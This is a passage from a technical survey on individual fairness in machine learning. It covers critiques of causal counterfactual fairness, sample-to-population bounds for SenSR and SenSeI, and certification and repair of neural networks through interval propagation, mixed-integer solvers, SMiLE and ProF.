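The experiments did not include SenSR or SenSeI, so they cannot show whether causal distances work better than projections. They also measured unfairness with the same kind of causal model that was used in training. A low unfair area therefore shows that training achieved its aim under that model, but the model's twins could still be wrong. Sex was the only sensitive attribute, so the COMPAS results do not measure unfairness with respect to race.

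### Equations that no data can check

The metric relies on additive noise, meaning that each feature is a function of its causes plus a background variable. This lets the developer recover the background variables by subtraction. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that real causal relationships may be more complicated.

A deeper difficulty, which Kusner and colleagues note, is that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments that intervene on every variable. For example, suppose U_E in the education equation, E = G + U_E, follows a standard normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric, an equation that adds U_E for women but subtracts it for men gives the same distribution of education for each group. But a man with an education of 2 has a twin with an education of 1 under the first equation, well above the average for women, and −1 under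 the second, equally far below it.

Background knowledge can make the first equation more plausible, since talent presumably helps both men and women. Kusner and colleagues regard such models as conjectures that new data may overturn. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under all the plausible models at once.

The correction can also create a larger gap than it removes if the coefficients are wrong. Suppose that being a man actually raises income by 1 in total, not 3. The score that adds 3 for women then gives a man's true twin two points more than him, whereas the raw income score would have given her one point less.

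### Who gets into the data

Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that the background variables are independent of each other, which rules out hidden common causes. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that, under this assumption, if the sensitive attribute has no causes in the model, the twins of the men in the data must as a group look exactly like the women. Such a match is normal in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment.

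Among law school applicants, it would mean that every man who applied would also have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied if he had been born female. This was false in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education. Fawkes and colleagues also consider a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who gets good enough grades to apply despite the disability would probably have done exceptionally well without it. But the fitted model may give this person a twin who is an average applicant, and so fail to compensate for the disability.

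For Adult, they prove that no model of this type can produce the right twins for sex. The dataset includes only people who work and earn more than a minimum amount, and women are about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. If the model's twins were right, each woman's male twin would be about 2.1 times (1/0.475) as likely as her to be included. But a woman in the census who meets the criteria is certain to be included, so her twin would need a probability of 2.1, which is impossible. The proof assumes that sex at birth is random in the general population, and needs no other knowledge of the true causal model.

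The Adult model of Ehyaei and colleagues is of this type, so their twins cannot all be correct. Fawkes and colleagues also prove that if a predictor treats the wrong twins from such a model equally, its outputs still have the same distribution for both sexes in the data, which is demographic parity. The 0% in the table may therefore describe a form of group fairness. The two definitions are still not equivalent, because a predictor that is fair under the true causal model can violate demographic parity.

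Besides the problem of selection, race is nothing like a randomised treatment even in the general population, so Fawkes and colleagues leave it out of their proof. A child's race correlates with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the model only moves the problem back one generation.

### What it means to change someone's gender

Some critics object to asking what would happen if a person's race or gender were different. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes an objection known as "no causation without manipulation", which holds that race cannot be a cause because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Others argue that race and gender shape so much of a person's life that two people who differ in either cannot be identical in everything else. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells a thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose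 job application is rejected. It is unclear whether her male counterpart was born male or only seems male to the employer, and whether he is pregnant.

Kasirzadeh and Smart develop the criticism in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). According to *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023), they list ten assumptions that people should check before using counterfactuals to protect a social category. The same paper illustrates the need for these checks with the gender pay gap. The gap is easy to measure, but its causal interpretation depends on which alternative world one imagines, such as one in which employers have no concept of gender.

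Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, changing the name on a résumé changes how employers perceive the applicant's race. They add that claims of unfairness assume a causal chain from race to the outcome. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* repeats a remark that many statisticians who deny that race or sex can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race and sex affect SAT scores. That may be a reason for suspicion, but it does not answer the statisticians' objection.

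The reply by Kusner and colleagues works best for narrow changes. A name is easy to replace, and Bertrand and Mullainathan did so in their correspondence study. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a definition of fairness based on the effect of changing such proxies, for example a name or the language spoken at home, instead of the attribute behind them. Changing only the proxy avoids cases like the pregnant man, but it also leaves education and income unchanged.

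A developer who wants to change more than the name has to say when the change happens. Fawkes and colleagues point out that if an applicant's sex changes at the moment of application, their grades are already fixed, so they should be compared with the same record with only the sex column changed. If the change happens at birth, the grades may change too. In the example, if the man's sex changes at application, he is compared with (0, 1, 1), and only the raw income score is fair. If it changes at birth, he is compared with (0, 0, −2), and only the adjusted score is fair.

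## What a result on the sample says about the population

A fair metric, whether it comes from a projection or a causal model, sets the transport cost for the people in a sample. A deployed model also scores people outside the sample, so the developer needs to know whether a low worst-case loss on the sample implies a low one in the population.

Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that a model can satisfy the original definition of individual fairness on every pair of people in a training set and still violate it in the population. If a model treats one person in a million unfairly, a random sample of 36,000 people includes none of those people about 96% of the time. Rothblum and Yona therefore require only that similar people receive similar treatment in all but a small share of randomly drawn pairs, and they show that this weaker property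 carries over from the sample to the population. The fairness conditions behind SenSR and SenSeI are also averages, which a sample can estimate.

### Four sources of error

Yurochkin and colleagues compare two worst-case losses for each model θ. V_n(θ) is the worst case over the ball around the n training records, under the metric the developer has learned. V(θ) is the worst case over the ball around the population, under the correct metric. Let δ_n be the largest difference between the two over all models in a class, such as all networks of a given size. With probability at least 1 − α,

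δ_n ≤ 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + LηD²/√ε + M√(log(2/α)/(2n))

The loss lies between 0 and M and changes by at most L per unit of distance. D is the largest distance between two people. No squared distance is wrong by more than ηD², where η is the error in the metric. The table shows each term for the Adult experiment, with 36,178 training records, ε = 0.001, α = 0.05 and L = D = M = 1.

| Term | Source of the error | Value |
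|---|---|---|
| 48C/√n | Choosing among many models | 0.25 × C |
| 48LD²/√(nε) | Choosing the multiplier λ | 8.0 |
| LηD²/√ε | Errors in the metric | 31.6 × η |
| M√(log(2/α)/(2n)) | Chance | 0.007 |

C measures the complexity of the class of models. Let N(r) be the smallest number of models we can pick so that, for every model in the class, one of the picked models has a loss within r of its loss on every possible record. C is the integral of √log N(r) over all r. For a class of two models whose losses differ by at most 1, C is at most √log 2, or about 0.83.

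Suppose some model in the class is both accurate and fair, with a worst-case loss of 0.32 in the population, and that any model's worst-case losses on the sample and in the population differ by at most δ_n = 0.03. The fair model's worst-case loss on the sample is then at most 0.35. The model that exactly minimises the worst-case loss on the sample also has a worst-case loss of at most 0.35 there, so its worst-case loss in the population is at most 0.38.

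Yurochkin and colleagues state this result as a limit on the gap between worst-case and ordinary loss. The gap can't exceed the worst-case loss, so 0.38 is also a loose limit on the gap. The fair model might have an ordinary loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.02, while the trained model has an ordinary loss of 0.05 and a gap of 0.33. The proposition allows this because SenSR minimises the worst-case loss rather than the gap.

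The other consequence is that the gap on the sample differs from the gap in the population by at most twice the bound on δ_n. This holds for every model in the class at once, which matters because training picks a model that looks good on the sample. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore call a small gap on the sample a certificate of individual fairness. (Their printed inequality limits only how far the sample gap can exceed the population gap. A certificate needs the reverse, which follows from the same argument.)

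### Where the budget enters the proof

The proof works with the dual problems for V and V_n, and has four steps:

1. Take the best multiplier for the sample, λ_n, and use it in the population's dual problem. This can only raise the dual value, so it gives an upper bound on V. The term λ_nε appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the difference between two averages of max[ℓ − λ_n d²], one over the population and one over the sample.
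2. In the sample average, replace the learned metric with the correct one. This changes each maximum by at most λ_nηD².
3. Show that λ_n is at most L/√ε.
4. Bound the difference between the two averages for all models and all multipliers up to that limit.

Exchanging the roles of sample and population gives the bound in the other direction.

The third step comes from *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017). If the adversary moves a person a distance r, the loss rises by at most Lr and the penalty is λr², so the net gain is at most L²/(4λ). The worst-case loss therefore exceeds the ordinary loss by at most λε + L²/(4λ) for every λ. The smallest value of this bound is L√ε, so the excess is at most L√ε. At the best multiplier, λε is no larger than this excess, so λ is at most L/√ε.

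With L = 1 and a budget of ε = 0.001, the multiplier can be at most 31.6. A smaller budget allows a higher multiplier, which magnifies errors in the metric and widens the range that the fourth step has to cover.

### The bound in numbers

For Adult, the budget term alone is about 8. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take a sample of about 230 million people. With the word task's larger budget of 0.1, it would take 2.3 million. Changing the units of distance would not help, because LD²/√ε stays the same. Setting D to 1 also favours the bound, since a change of occupation alone can produce a squared distance of up to 2.

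The squared distance is partly responsible. In Lee and Raginsky's version for plain distance, the term is 48LD/√n, which doesn't depend on the budget. It equals 0.25 for the Adult dataset, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a sample of 230,000 people.

Even with squared distance, the figure of 230 million reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. Another theorem in the same paper by Lee and Raginsky contains only the logarithm of the multiplier. If the metric is correct, then with probability at least 1 − α every model in the class satisfies

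V ≤ V_n + ε + M√(log(λ_n + 1)/n) + 24C/√n + M√(log(2/α)/(2n))

We can see why by rounding λ_n up to a whole number, which adds at most ε to the dual value. The proof then has to compare averages only for whole-number multipliers. This argument needs a bounded loss and the dual formula but no limit on the slope L. It therefore also works for a fair metric, although Lee and Raginsky state the theorem for ordinary metrics.

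For λ_n = 31.6, the two terms that replace the budget term add up to about 0.011. Even without any assumption about L, the multiplier is at most M/ε, because λ_nε cannot exceed the worst-case loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) uses the same limit. At this limit, which is 1,000 here, the two terms add up to 0.015.

The remaining term is the complexity term, 24C/√n. According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024), C grows with the square root of the number of parameters for many common types of model, including neural networks. The Adult network has about 4,300 parameters. If C were the square root of that number, about 65, the term would be about 8, and the bound would again be useless. C also depends on how large the weights can be.

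An auditor can avoid the complexity term by testing one finished model on fresh data, because C is zero for a class with a single model. For Adult's test set of roughly 9,000 people, with M = 1 and a multiplier of at most 1,000, the theorem implies that, with 95% probability, V exceeds V_n by at most about 0.04. This assumes that the auditor has the correct metric and can compute V_n exactly.

### More data does not correct the metric

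The metric-error term, LηD²/√ε, does not contain n, so collecting more training records does not reduce it. With L = D = 1 and ε = 0.001, η must be below about 0.003 to keep the term below 0.1. Yurochkin and colleagues call their treatment of this error crude, and the actual effect may be much smaller than the bound.

For a Mahalanobis metric, η is at most the error in the matrix Σ, so the metric-error term approaches zero as the estimate of Σ approaches the correct matrix. But part of the error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues prove for FACE, 1/(r − 1), does not shrink as the developer collects more comparable pairs. The ratio r is higher when sensitive differences dominate the variation within pairs. If r is 11, the metric-error term could be as large as 3.2. To bring the term below 0.1, r would have to be at least about 320, which means the pairs would have to differ in almost nothing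 except the sensitive attribute.

The other part of the error in Σ does shrink as the number of comparable pairs increases, rather than the number of training records. It grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a 300-dimensional word embedding needs about 7.5 times as many pairs as a record with 40 features to reach the same precision.

### When the distance is exactly zero

SenSR's bound assumes that two records with the same label satisfy

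|ℓ(x, y) − ℓ(x′, y)| ≤ L · d_x(x, x′)

Yurochkin and colleagues stress that this L may be much larger than the constant in the definition of individual fairness, so most models that meet the assumption are not meaningfully fair. This is true for people at a positive distance from each other, but at distance zero the right-hand side is zero for every L.

With Σ = I − P, moving along the sensitive directions covers zero distance. The assumption then holds only for models whose loss is already constant along those directions. It fails for the ordinary word classifier, which gives very different scores to names at distance zero from each other, and for most other networks that SenSR is meant to correct. Yurochkin and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their assumptions.

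The assumption also makes much of the bound redundant. The worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most L√ε (see the calculation for the multiplier), which is 0.032 for L = 1 and ε = 0.001. For every model in the class, this gap is therefore between 0 and 0.032 on both the sample and the population, so the two gaps differ by at most 0.032, however small the sample is. The budget term falls below 0.032 only when the sample has more than 2.3 billion people.

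For the theorem to cover models that do rely on names, movement along the sensitive directions must add a small positive amount to the distance. Suppose a sensitive change of length s adds μs² to the squared distance, and a change of length 1 can raise the loss by 1. Then L must be at least 1/√μ. For the adversary to be able to move everyone that far within the budget, μ can be at most ε, so L is at least 1/√ε, or 31.6. This raises the budget term for Adult from 8 to about 250.

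Ehyaei and colleagues avoid the charge by limiting how fast the loss changes when the adversary shifts a person's background variables. If these shifts do not change the sensitive attribute, as in their dual formula, the loss can differ between twins by any amount up to M. The limit on the multiplier still holds if one measures the adversary's gain from the worst twin's loss instead of the person's own. Lee and Raginsky's logarithmic bound does not need the charge either, because it has no L.

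Le and Malick's main theorem also excludes exact zeros, since it requires a positive cost between any two different records. It offers a different kind of guarantee, that the worst-case loss on the sample is at least the ordinary loss in the population. Earlier proofs ensured this by making the ball large enough to contain the population, which requires a radius that shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for d features. With 40 features and 36,178 people, n^(−1/d) is still 0.77. Le and Malick reduce the required radius to a constant divided by √n, but the constant is at least 48MC. Even with M = C = 1, the budget for Adult would have to exceed 0.25, 250 times what SenSR used.

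### SenSeI's bound

SenSeI penalises the largest average change in output, R(h). Let R_n(h) be its value on the sample. Yurochkin and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every model in the class satisfies

|R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ 48(J + D_X D_Y/ε)/√n + D_Y√(log(2/α)/(2n))

D_X is the largest transport cost between two people, D_Y is the largest difference between two outputs, and J measures the complexity of the class in the same way as C. The theorem assumes that all three are finite and places no limit on how fast the output changes with distance. It therefore covers models whose output depends on names, even if changing a name has zero transport cost.

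This is possible because Yurochkin and Sun use λ ≤ D_Y/ε in place of L/√ε. They call this limit "admittedly a crude bound", and it makes the result depend more strongly on the budget ε. For Adult, where SenSeI's budget was 0.01, the part of the bound that contains ε is about 25 if D_X = D_Y = 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a sample of 2.3 billion people. For the biographies, with about 280,000 training examples and a budget of 0.1, the same part is 0.9. For the toxic comments, the budget was zero, so the bound is infinite.

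Setting D_Y to 1 is also optimistic, because the experiments measured squared differences in logits. If a two-class model's probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.999 and its two logits always sum to zero, D_Y is about 48, and the figure for Adult rises from 25 to about 1,200. Rounding the multiplier, as in the logarithmic bound for the loss, would remove most of the dependence on ε here too. The theorem also takes the metric as given, so it has no term for errors in the metric.

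Yurochkin and Sun's guarantee for training limits unfairness more directly than SenSR's. Let h₀ be any model in the class, with average loss L(h₀). If ĥ exactly minimises the average loss plus ρ times the penalty on the sample, their result implies that

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h₀) + L(h₀)/ρ + sampling error

One possible h₀ is a constant model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5, which has zero penalty and a loss of 0.69. With ρ = 40, as in the Adult experiment, R(ĥ) is then at most 0.017 plus sampling error. A large ρ therefore guarantees a small change in output even if no model in the class is both fair and accurate, though the trained model may predict poorly.

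### Exact minima and gradient training

Both training guarantees apply to models that exactly minimise the objective on the sample. Yurochkin and colleagues nevertheless write that their proposition "guarantees Algorithm 2 trains an individually fair ML model", where Algorithm 2 is SenSR's gradient method. For SenSeI, Yurochkin and Sun cite a theorem that the gradient of the objective becomes small as training continues if the objective is smooth. The gradient can also be small at a poor local minimum, and the networks in their text experiments use ReLU units, whose kinks violate the smoothness condition.

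If SenSR's training stops at a worst-case loss 0.1 above the minimum on the sample, the guarantee for the population also weakens by 0.1. For a neural network, the developer usually does not know how large this gap is.

The certificate holds for every model in the class, regardless of how well training went. But the developer has to know V_n, and computing it requires finding the worst point for each person. If a gradient search stops at the lower peak for everyone in the sample, as it can in the earlier example with peaks of 0.5 and 2, the computed worst-case loss is 0.5 when the true value is 2. A larger sample would not reveal the error, because the same search would repeat it. A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas a certificate requires a proven upper bound that covers every point the adversary can reach.

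## Proved bounds for a given neural network

Verification programs are designed to prove the upper bounds that a gradient search cannot provide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a benchmark that tests whether such proofs are sound. Its designers planted violations that gradient searches have trouble finding, to expose programs that wrongly declare a network safe. One program in the competition, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and local searches, so its "safe" verdicts are not proofs, though they are probably right.

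### One person, a population, or everyone

A local guarantee limits how much the model's output can differ between one person and anyone within a distance ρ of them. A global guarantee gives the same limit for every possible record. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, object that a global guarantee must also cover people who will never apply, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan, and that this makes proofs very slow.

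They propose a compromise, which they also call distributional individual fairness. Let I(h, x, ρ) be the largest difference between h(x) and the output for anyone within distance ρ of x. A model satisfies their condition with tolerance δ if

max over P with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε of E_P[I(h, x, ρ)] ≤ δ

(They write γ for the budget ε, δ for ρ, and ε for the tolerance.) The distance ρ determines who counts as similar, and the budget ε determines how far the population may shift, for instance when a lender starts to use a model in another state. Here ε limits the average distance, not the average squared distance.

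Yurochkin and Sun's definition has only one budget, and compares each person's output before and after the adversary moves them. In Wicker and colleagues' definition, the adversary first moves people and then compares them with their new neighbours. Suppose everyone lies 0.1 from a cut-off where the output jumps from 0 to 1, and ρ and ε are both 0.05. Under Wicker and colleagues' definition, the adversary can move everyone 0.05 closer to the cut-off, so that each person has a similar person on the other side, and the worst-case difference is 1. Under Yurochkin and Sun's definition, an adversary with the same average distance of 0.05 can move only half the people across the cut-off, so the largest average change is 0.5.

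### A box around each person

Finding I(h, x, ρ) exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues compute an upper bound. As in the attacks by Doherty and colleagues, the squared distance is (x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′), so the people within distance ρ of x lie in an ellipsoid that extends ρ√S_ii from x along feature i. Wicker and colleagues first enclose this ellipsoid in a box with those half-widths, because a box is easier to handle.

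For the matrix S from the earlier example, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and ρ = 0.1, the box lets each feature change by up to 0.1. It includes the change (0.1, −0.1), which lies well outside the ellipsoid. A proof can include such changes because covering extra people can only raise the bound.

How much the bound rises depends on the model. For a linear score with weights w, the largest change inside the ellipsoid is ρ√(wᵀSw). The score x₁ + x₂ can change by 0.19 inside the ellipsoid and by 0.2 inside the box, so the box bound is nearly exact. The score x₁ − x₂ can change by only 0.063 inside the ellipsoid, but still by 0.2 inside the box.

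The box fits the ellipsoid especially badly when sensitive changes add little to the distance. Suppose the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8), and moving a length t along it adds only 0.01t² to the squared distance. With ρ = 0.05, the ellipsoid extends 0.5 along this direction and 0.05 across it, and the box has half-widths of 0.30 and 0.40. The score 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, which sensitive changes do not affect, can change by 0.05 inside the ellipsoid and by 0.48 inside the box. If the added amount is only 0.0001t², the score can change by 4.8 inside the box, although it is exactly as fair as before. If sensitive changes add nothing to the distance, the box is infinite unless the features have limits.

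This problem does not arise when the sensitive direction is a single column, since the box is then long in that column and narrow in all the others. For mixed directions, aligning the box with the ellipsoid's axes helps, and in this example gives exactly 0.05. Wicker and colleagues say some earlier methods do this. A developer could also avoid the box by applying the formula ρ√(wᵀSw) to each unit in the network's first layer.

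Every box becomes looser as the number of features grows. In two dimensions, a round ball fills 79% of the smallest box around it, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25%.

Wicker and colleagues say that their experiments use SenSR's metric, but their appendix sets S = I − P, while SenSR uses I − P in place of S⁻¹. Their S has no inverse, and it makes the box narrower along the sensitive directions instead of wider. For the sensitive direction (0.6, 0.8), the half-widths would be 0.8ρ and 0.6ρ. If the experiments followed the appendix, the certificates cover small changes to each feature but not large changes along the sensitive directions, which SenSR counts as zero distance.

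### Passing the box through the network

The next step finds a range of outputs that covers everyone in the box. Interval bound propagation does this one layer at a time. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example with a sensitive feature x₁ between 0 and 8 and another feature x₂ between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden units:

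h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

Its output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and the decision is positive if the output is at least zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the box by its centre, (4, 0), and its half-widths, (4, 1).
2. Apply the weights to the centre and their absolute values to the half-widths. For both hidden units, the centre is 4 and the half-width is 4 + 6 = 10, so the input lies between −6 and 14.
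3. Apply the maximum with zero to both ends, which gives a range from 0 to 14.
4. Do the same for the output layer. The output lies between −1.8 and 1.

The method sends two sets of numbers through the network, so it takes about as long as two ordinary predictions. Wicker and colleagues suggest this is fast enough to check individual decisions as they are made.

The true range in this example is −0.6 to 1. An output of −1.8 would require both hidden units to equal 14, which happens only if x₂ is 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval propagation misses this conflict because it treats the units as independent. The person at the centre of the box has an output of 0.2, and nobody else's output in the box differs from that by more than 0.8. Wicker and colleagues' bound is the width of the interval, 2.8.

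Tighter methods keep a linear formula for each unit. Here, h₁ is at most 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2, and h₂ is at most 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2. When we add the two formulas, x₂ cancels, and the lower end of the output range rises from −1.8 to −0.96.

The errors build up in larger networks. Wicker and colleagues' bounds rose steadily with network size, but that does not mean the larger networks were less fair.

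### From local bounds to the Wasserstein ball

Suppose the adversary moves person i by a distance φ_i. Anyone similar to the moved person is then within ρ + φ_i of where that person started. The moved person and the new neighbour both lie in a box of this larger size around the original record, so their outputs differ by at most the width of its output interval. (This is why the method uses the full width, even though a local guarantee needs only the largest difference from the centre.)

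Let Ī(x_i, r) be this width for a box of radius r. The upper bound is then

max over φ_1, …, φ_n ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σ Ī(x_i, ρ + φ_i), where the average φ_i is at most ε

The adversary now chooses one distance for each person instead of a whole new record. For example, let ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the width is r for half of the people and 3r for the other half. With no movement, the average bound is 0.10. The adversary does best by moving only the second half, each by 0.2, which uses the whole budget. Their bound rises to 3 × (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the average becomes 0.40.

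The result is a certificate only if the program finds the true maximum. Wicker and colleagues argue that their gradient-like method converges because each width can only grow with distance, but a sum of growing functions can still have several local maxima under a shared budget. They tested convergence on 15 combinations of dataset and training method by comparing the results with a search over a fine grid of distances. In six of the 15 cases, their method stopped below the grid's value, by up to 0.033 when typical values were about 0.3, so the number it returned was not a strict upper bound.

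The dual problem would avoid this weakness. For any λ ≥ 0, the worst case is at most

λε + (1/n) Σ_i max over φ ≥ 0 of [Ī(x_i, ρ + φ) − λφ]

In the example, λ = 3 gives 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, the exact maximum. A poor choice of λ makes the bound looser but never invalid. Each maximum is over a single distance, so a program can check a grid of distances and round up between grid points. The dual also covers an adversary that splits one person's mass between two places, which the formula above does not allow. For 1,000 people and outputs between 0 and 1, such a split can add at most 0.001.

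### Training with the bound

An ordinary network rarely gets a useful certificate, so Wicker and colleagues also use their bounds as penalties during training. The first of three versions penalises the average local bound, with no shift in the population. The second penalises the upper bound over the whole Wasserstein ball. The third penalises a lower bound found by gradient search, because the upper bound can be too loose early in training to be much use.

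They trained networks with two layers of 256 units on US census data to predict whether people have a job, have health insurance, or earn more than $50,000. The table gives accuracy and the upper bound for 1,000 people in the test set, with ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| Training | Accuracy, employment | Bound, employment | Accuracy, insurance | Bound, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender column removed | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
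| SenSR | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| Penalty on local bounds | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| Penalty on lower bound over the ball | 73.8% | 0.091 | 69.8% | 0.136 |
| Penalty on upper bound over the ball | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound near 1 is uninformative about fairness. SenSR's high bounds therefore do not prove that its networks are unfair. Penalising the bound can make a network fairer, but it can also just make the network easier to analyse, and we cannot distinguish these effects from the table.

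The penalty on the upper bound reduced accuracy most on the income task, from 82.0% to 72.5%, while lowering the bound from 1.000 to 0.042. By Wicker and colleagues' formula, sampling error for 1,000 people can be about 0.04, which is about as large as this bound.

The effect on group fairness was mixed. With the same penalty on the income task, the gap in demographic parity between men and women fell from 0.074 to zero, but the gap in equalised odds, which compares error rates, rose from 0.027 to 0.094.

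To choose a realistic budget, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on data from California and measured how far apart the populations of different states are. They set ε at the upper quartile of these distances, so a quarter of the pairs of states are further apart than the certificate covers. The budget was 0.15 for the employment task and 0.4 for the insurance task. Shifts between 2015 and 2021 were smaller than those between states.

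The lower bounds were close to the worst average that Wicker and colleagues observed in any state. The upper bounds were higher, especially for networks trained without the new penalties. In a small network with two layers of 16 units, the upper bound grew to almost ten times the lower bound as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2, and the true worst case could be anywhere between the two.

On a laptop, training with the penalty on local bounds took less than five minutes for networks with more than 4,000 units, and training with the penalty on the lower bound took less than an hour.

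### The cost of a global guarantee

A global guarantee has to cover every pair of similar people. Benussi and colleagues (2022) and Khedr and Shoukry (2023) use mixed-integer programming to search for the similar pair whose outputs differ most. The programme contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and requires the two inputs to be similar. Each ReLU unit has a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is active. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy to solve. The solver branches on the variables and discards any branch in which it can prove the difference in output stays small.

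In the worst case, each additional variable doubles the work. A network with 32 hidden units needs 64 variables for a pair of people, which gives about 18 quintillion combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them, but training with this method is still slow. Wicker and colleagues cite training times of up to 12 hours for 32 hidden units on a machine with several graphics processors.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. In the worst case, however, even a millionfold speed-up lets a solver handle only about 20 more yes-or-no variables in the same time.

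Ruoss and colleagues (2020) divide the task in two. They certify that an encoder, which turns each record into a new list of numbers, keeps similar people close together. Any classifier that uses these numbers then needs only a guarantee that small changes in them have little effect on its output. For example, if the encoder keeps similar people within 0.1 of each other, and the classifier's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then the outputs for similar people differ by at most 0.2. Several classifiers can share one certified encoder, but each needs its own guarantee.

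Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of a record and averages the outputs. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and two people are 0.1 apart, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap by 92%. Their average outputs can then differ by at most 0.08 if outputs lie between 0 and 1. A program can only estimate these averages from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty, which is why Wicker and colleagues consider it much weaker than a proof. The noise also obscures relevant features, which can reduce accuracy.

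### Building the guarantee into the network

More recent work reduces the computation needed for global proofs by changing the network's design. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) adds two small networks to a large one. For each person, the small networks compute a lower and an upper limit for each number in the large network's last hidden layer. The combined network moves any number outside its limits to the nearest limit, and a linear layer then computes the output.

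The solver can therefore ignore the large network. Suppose the hidden layer has a single number, with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 for one person, and 0.3 and 0.6 for the same record with a different race. Whatever the large network computes, the two values differ by at most 0.4. In the fairness experiments, the large network had two layers of 32 ReLU units and each small network had four units, so the solver handles 16 units instead of 128 for a pair of people.

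Training alternates between improving accuracy and penalising the unfair pairs that the solver finds. A final phase adjusts the weights until the solver proves that no unfair pair exists. If the solver can't prove this, it still returns an upper bound on the violation.

Francobaldi and colleagues trained 15 fair models, five each for reoffending, law school admission and crime rates. For all 15, the solver proved that changing race could not shift the output by more than the chosen limit. The limits range from strict to very loose. The tightest for reoffending is 0.2 in log-odds, which allows a probability of 0.5 to rise to 0.55. The loosest for law school admission is 5, which allows the same probability to rise to 0.993. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and more accurate than networks trained with Khedr and Shoukry's method, which reduces violations but does not guarantee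 that there are none.

In these experiments, two people counted as similar only if they differed in race and nothing else. A developer could get a stronger guarantee by deleting the race column, since similar people would then always get the same output. The proof is more useful if the model must keep race as an input, or if similarity covers other features too. SMiLE lets the developer include other features by setting a range for the difference in each one.

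Francobaldi and colleagues used such ranges in a separate test where the network had to recognise zeros among handwritten digits. They proved limits on the change in log-odds between any two images whose pixels differ by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.9%, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary network. They did not try this for fairness, so it is unclear how much a global guarantee would reduce accuracy when people can also differ in features that correlate with race.

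### Repairing a finished network

Ma and colleagues' method, ProF, starts from a trained network. It takes 100 people from the training data and, for each person, considers the set of all similar records. It first uses gradient steps to narrow the intervals in the last hidden layer. A mixed-integer solver then searches for the smallest change to the output layer that gives every record in a set the same decision. The solver needs one yes-or-no variable per person, for whether their set is accepted or rejected, so the number of these variables does not grow with the network.

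Tighter bounds allow a smaller repair. In the example with two hidden units, interval propagation would require moving both output weights from −0.1 to about −0.036, while the linear formulas require moving them only to −0.051.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing data, with gender, race or age as the sensitive attribute. They took the networks from earlier verification studies and did not report their sizes. The table shows averages over nine combinations of dataset and attribute. GRFT, the strongest of the three methods compared with ProF, retrains the network on unfair pairs.

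| Share of people with an unfair case | Original network | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people used for the repair | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Random points in the input space | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |

ProF took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for GRFT. Only the zero in the first row is proved. The other two rows show that the repair usually carries over to new people, but four automatic search tools still found between 5% and 16% as many unfair cases in the repaired networks as in the original ones.

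As in the tests of SMiLE, deleting the sensitive column would remove all the unfair cases in the table. Ma and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which similar people could differ slightly in another feature, such as by one hour of work per week in the Adult dataset. ProF again left no unfair cases among the 100 people, and reduced the share of unfair cases in the full datasets from 6.68% to 0.52%. These tests still allow only one small difference besides the sensitive attribute, so they cover a much narrower set of similar people than a fair metric that discounts many correlated features would.

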